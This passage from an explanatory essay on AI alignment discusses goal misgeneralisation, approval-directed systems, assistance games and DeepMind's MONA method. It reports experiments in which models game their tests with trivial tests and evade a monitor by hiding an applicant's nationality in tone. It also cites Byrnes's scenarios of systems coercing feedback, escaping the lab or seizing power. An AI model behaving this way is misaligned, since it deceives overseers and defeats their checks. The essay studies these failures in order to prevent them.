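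- The language model Gopher saw ten examples of working out an expression, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6.

They acknowledge that many of their examples were built to show the problem, so the examples don't reveal how common it is. The same is true of the language models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), which were deliberately built to do well in training and then generalise wrongly. Such models are useful for testing whether developers would notice the failure.

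*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related theoretical point about systems that learn from an evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a system that answers honestly and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict receive the same feedback, so training may produce either. Their answers differ only on questions the evaluator would get wrong.

### Attempts at prevention

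The simplest remedy is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But to know what to vary, the designer must already have found the flaw, in this case that the coin is always on the right.

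Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to automatically find cases that reveal whether a system has learned the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in one corner. If the cheese is there in 99 mazes out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99 out of 1, so ordinary training does little to change this behavior.

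Regret is the difference between the best possible result in a maze and the result the mouse gets. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and uses them for training, so it keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best average result on any mixture of the mazes considered. Ordinary training does not guarantee this if mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough.

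Their experiments partly support this. In two of three games, ordinary training failed until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished between the two goals, and in the third until about 1 per cent did. The most advanced regret method, given the exact best result for each level, worked with as few as one such level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best result in a game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training, because training had rarely produced a good result in the distinguishing levels. The method also needs a way to generate these levels and a reward that is correct in them.

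Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 new CoinRun levels without rewards and work out two goals that fit its training: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that pursued both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Agent after a person chose the right goal | 71.7% |

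The person only had to choose between two pictures. The result comes from a company testing its own proprietary method in one game, and even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

An agent can also ask for help in an unfamiliar situation. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that asking for help consistently improved results in CoinRun. But when the agent used signals from inside its network to decide when to ask, it asked only after it had made mistakes. The network apparently did not represent the coin at all, so it did not register a coin in a new place as unusual.

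It would help to know in advance which goal an agent is likely to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, most of them on one object and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, and many of these objects were new to the agent. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, as in the Elo system, predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

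Shape generally mattered more than colour, but which feature an agent follows depends on the set-up. In a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, so a developer who changes a system's reward late in training may leave part of the old goal in place.

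### Unusual play in Go and new rules in chess

Games let us separate the objective from what a program has learned about it, because the rules determine who has won even in positions nobody has seen before. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat the opponent.

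An opponent drew the Go program KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a ring of KataGo's stones, then captured the ring. Human players learned the tactic and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had the correct objective, winning, but its learned estimates were badly wrong about such rings, probably because they are rare in games between strong players.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, but new opponents still found ways to win. Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new opponents, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

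In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues retrained AlphaZero separately for each of nine altered versions of chess. Because AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, nobody had to write a new evaluation function. In one version, stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw, and changing that rule was enough to change the objective AlphaZero trained on.

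The researchers also estimated what the pieces were worth in each version. In ordinary chess, a queen was worth about 9.5 pawns and a knight about 3. When pawns could also move sideways, they became so useful that a queen was worth only about 6 of them and a knight about 2. Shannon's formula would still score trading a queen for seven pawns as a loss worth 2 pawns, but by the new estimates the trade gains about 1.

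The comparison between the two cases is imperfect. AlphaZero played many games under the new rules before anyone judged it, while KataGo faced its opponent using estimates from ordinary games. Without retraining, AlphaZero would also have misjudged pawns that can move sideways. The rules of a new game also stay fixed while a program learns them, but an opponent can keep looking for new weaknesses.

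A programmer who relies on a hand-written formula therefore has to foresee that letting pawns move sideways will change the value of a queen. A learned evaluation needs data from the new game, and until it is trained on that data it will keep producing confident scores. The definition of a win doesn't need to change, but a program trained on it still has to play games under the new conditions and see who wins. The robot near the lava can't learn this way, because its first bad result would destroy it. Unless its designer can simulate lava, she has to foresee the danger or rely on the robot to act cautiously.

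## Should a machine pursue a goal or seek approval for its actions?

The engineer in the lava example gave her robot a goal and let it find a route. She could instead have trained it to predict how she would rate each move and to make the move with the highest predicted rating. Such a robot might stop at the edge of the lava even if its training never included any, because she would object to driving in. Whether it stopped would depend on how accurately it predicted her ratings on an unfamiliar map.

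Paul Christiano proposed training systems in this way and calls them approval-directed. The two kinds of system choose an action a as follows:

goal-directed: the a that maximises E[worth of the outcome | a]

approval-directed: the a that maximises the overseer's predicted approval of a

An approval-directed system can still act with the future in mind. A bakery manager approves of buying flour today because she expects to sell bread tomorrow. But the planning depends on her forecast, and she won't approve a plan that makes no sense to her.

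### Christiano's argument

Many researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than good actions, and Christiano answers them in *Learn policies or goals?*. A goal is often the simplest description of good behaviour. For example, the definition of checkmate takes a few lines, but a list of the best move in every chess position would not fit on any computer. Christiano asks the reader to imagine working for an alien overseer and wanting its approval. The reader could watch the aliens, infer what they value by inverse reinforcement learning, and help them get it. An approval-directed system could do the same, and so benefit from the simpler description that a goal provides.

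Data about goals is also plentiful, while rating a system's individual decisions takes an overseer's time. Christiano thinks a system would need only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to results she wants. The system could learn what those results are by observing people in many other situations.

Approval also seems to limit a system to the overseer's level of ability, because she can't reward an action if she doesn't see its merit. Christiano proposes bootstrapping, in which the overseer judges actions with the help of another approval-directed system. If the two together can evaluate a more capable system, that system can help her evaluate the next one. The rival approach, which Christiano finds appealing but unproven, is to separate people's aims from their mistakes and pursue the aims with better reasoning.

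Christiano prefers seeking approval to pursuing an inferred goal, even if an approval-directed system would infer goals anyway, because an inferred goal is only an approximation and a system that treats it as a means to approval can depart from it when people would object. The flight-booking assistant described earlier had learned weights that favoured expensive night flights. If it had used them only to draw up a shortlist, and had predicted the traveller's objection, it could have booked the cheap daytime flight.

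Christiano concludes that an approval-directed system will do at least as well as one based on inverse reinforcement learning. That is plausible if "well" means earning approval, but the approval-directed system may produce worse results, as the following made-up example shows.

| Plan | True worth | Score under the inferred goal | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Brilliant but strange | 10 | 10 | 4 |
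| Exploits an error in the inferred goal | −20 | 12 | 1 |
| Hides a fault from the overseer | −20 | −20 | 9 |

With only the familiar and the strange plan available, the goal-directed system gets 10 and the approval-directed one gets 7. If another plan exploits an error in the inferred goal, the goal-directed system chooses it and gets −20, while the approval-directed one still gets 7. A plan with a hidden fault misleads only the approval-directed system, so that system does worse. The better system therefore depends on whether the inferred goal or the overseer's judgment has the worse errors.

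The claim also assumes that training will produce a system that infers goals. Flattery may be easier to learn, as it was for the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. In the flight example, the assistant must predict the traveller's objection from something other than the faulty weights, or the prediction will repeat their error. Bootstrapping works only if the overseer and assistant can judge each new system, and errors may accumulate. If each of 20 stages had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that no later stage caught, the final system would have about an 18 per cent chance of containing a fault.

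### Uncertainty about what a person wants

Another approach gives the machine a fixed aim, to serve a person's objective, but leaves it uncertain what that objective is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ (theta), which represents what the person wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches her. Researchers now call this an assistance game. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

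In the paper's main example, a robot helps a person make office supplies. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose, to simplify, that the person values one kind at 1 point per item and the other at 0, and that the robot can ask her which kind she values before it starts.

| Probability that she wants paperclips | Best action without asking | Expected points | Most that an answer is worth |
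|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of each | 50 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 paperclips | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 90 paperclips | 89.1 | 0.9 |

With an answer, the robot always earns 90 points. At even odds it should therefore ask unless interrupting her reduces the reward by more than 40 points, but at 99 per cent it should ask only if the reduction is less than 0.9. Nobody has to write a separate rule about when to ask, because the shared reward already makes information valuable.

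The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In the original version, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and she makes two items before the robot makes its batch. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, but a robot that saw her make them would infer that she clearly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 points on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this teaching because it assumes that she makes whatever is worth most to her.

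The main objection is that a robot with a wrong model of the person can become confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the robot assumes that she picks the item she wants nine times in ten, and it sees her take paperclips twice. Starting from even odds, it calculates odds of 81 to 1 that she wants paperclips, a probability of about 99 per cent, and no longer has much reason to ask. But if she took paperclips because the box of staples was empty, her choices are not evidence of what she wants, and the true odds are still even. The robot makes 90 paperclips with an expected worth of 45, although asking her one question would have secured a worth of 90.

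More choices of the same kind would increase the robot's confidence. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that loses confidence because of what a person does would typically choose not to act. That helps when the person's behaviour is puzzling, but the robot's model predicts that someone who wants paperclips would take them twice. A rating of the robot's actual plan would reveal the mistake, which is an advantage of asking for approval directly.

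Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how a robot's assumptions about human error affect its learning. A simulated person demonstrated a route on a grid, and the robot then acted alone. It did best when it assumed a moderate amount of error, because random behaviour gives no information about the objective and many objectives fit perfect behaviour equally well.

Assistance games are also hard to solve at a realistic scale. Most earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for a program to assign a probability to each one.

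### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of Christiano's idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of crediting an action with all the rewards that follow it, MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training passes no later rewards back to the action, as if γ were 0 in the discounted return. The step-by-step rewards for mathematical reasoning described earlier don't have this effect by themselves, because ordinary training still adds later rewards to the credit for earlier steps.

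Suppose a language model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. An overseer rates the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. The figures are made up.

| | Rating of the tests | Share passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA teaches it to write thorough ones by comparing only the ratings from the test-writing stage.

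Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using another language model to rate the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that did little more than pass them. When trained with MONA using the same ratings, the model received less observed reward, but its programs did better on higher-quality hidden tests.

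In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed why this worked. The rater's instructions were to judge only whether each test was correct, and a trivial test can be correct. If trivial and thorough tests had received the same rating, MONA would not have trained the model to prefer either. Lindner thought the rater probably also favoured thorough tests slightly, as a person would. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the result depends partly on having a rater that favours thorough tests.

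In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way did not trigger the monitor to any significant extent, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality.

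The model trained without MONA had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of her low debts. For an English applicant with the same figures, it warned that she had very little money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. The MONA model also scored about as well as it could without using nationality. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid it in the tone, which suggests that the monitor had less influence than the set-up implies.

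The last experiment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but if the agent blocked the camera with one box, it could push in both. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 30, the honest solution earns 0.9 points and the exploit earns 1.7. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned the exploit, but the MONA agent did not. In the main test, however, the MONA agent's approval came from a perfect forecast based on the desired behaviour, and a designer would rarely have such a forecast. With noisier forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, though some settings still gave good results without the exploit.

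The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, the researchers also had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because doing so improved the copy's decisions.

A forecast can cause the same problem if it correctly predicts a result without showing how the result comes about. Traders in a prediction market might forecast a high score for a loan summary because they have noticed the hidden nationality. An overseer who sees only the forecast would then approve the exploit without knowing it. Filan pointed out that an overseer who fails to foresee the high score is safer here than one who foresees it without knowing its cause.

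MONA also can't stop a system from misleading its overseer within a single step, for instance by flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, provided designers keep each step small enough to judge.

MONA lowers the observed reward, which is a loss in performance when the reward is correct. This did no harm in these experiments because the lost reward came from exploits, but the researchers had designed the tasks to contain exploits. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the overseer would not have forecast its value.

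Filan replied that commentators had taken the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's forecasts to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expected such systems to considerably outperform their overseers, because he often recognises good research proposals that he would not have thought of himself. The paper recommended monitoring for exploits and correcting them in the systems of early 2025 before resorting to MONA.

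### The dispute over learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook mentioned earlier, want rewards to depend more on the consequences of actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they criticise "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measured results such as exam marks, resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. People can also supply these rewards by reporting on results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

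Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the software can check each proof exactly, while a heart-rate monitor gives only a rough measure of a person's health. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

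To let users steer such a system, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements according to the user's goal. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might be

0.5 × gain in sleep + 0.3 × gain in steps + 0.2 × fall in resting heart rate

The weights here are made up. If the user reports that she is exhausted, the system could lower the weight on her step count. It maximises a reward based on the measurements, and that reward changes over time to increase her satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

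Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied that this leaves a technical problem unsolved, because designers still don't know what reward and training would make a highly capable system want what they intend. He reprints part of his reply in *Reward Function Design*, a collection of his ideas on the subject.

Part of his concern is reward hacking. If the reward includes human feedback, a capable system could force people to give it good feedback, and his deliberately extreme example is kidnapping their families. Flattery is a milder way to get good feedback, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a system can flatter users without planning to.

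Byrnes also expects goal misgeneralisation. A system that plans ahead has to judge its plans by a learned estimate of value, since the reward comes only after it acts. He compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned judgement rejects it, although the drug would feel rewarding. Some people take medication that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding. That is sensible for the person, but a designer would not want a system to alter its own reward. Feedback can correct the system's estimates after a bad plan, but by then the system may have copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its reward.

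Silver and Sutton's adjustments would probably work for mistakes that users can see and reverse, such as a fitness plan with too much walking. Byrnes worries about hidden or irreversible mistakes, and Wiener's warning also concerned machines that people can't stop in time. Byrnes's case is mainly about future systems that learn the way the brain does. He applies it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and he argued in a July 2026 post that they still come mostly from imitation.

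### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

In his later work on reward functions, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. As noted earlier, such a reward penalises only the lies that get caught. Silver and Sutton's measurements fit this definition, and so does approval based only on a system's visible behaviour.

People often follow norms when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks this is partly because the brain rewards thoughts as well as events. Imagining how an admired friend would see us gives a small, immediate reward, even if the friend never finds out. He suggests that we sometimes call this pride.

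He uses a spider as an example to explain the mechanism. Evolution could build a reflex that makes the sight of a large spider unpleasant. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. But knowing that a spider is nearby is also unpleasant, so people have a reason to move away. To discourage deception in the same way, a designer would need a reward that responds when a system thinks about deceiving someone, whether or not it gets caught.

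Byrnes also suggests scoring plans by what happens along the way. In his example, a system that makes paperclips rates each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and whether people remain in control. If only the final situation counted, the system could seize power, make its paperclips and then hand power back. Scoring the whole plan would penalize seizing power, much as an overseer would object to it.

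These ideas are still sketches, and Byrnes says he doesn't have all the answers. Rewarding thoughts requires a reliable way to read them, and training on those readings could teach a system to think in ways the readings miss. METR had a similar concern about training against a model's written reasoning. In February 2026, Byrnes published a defence of using such readings in training, calling the defence "highly contingent" in its title.
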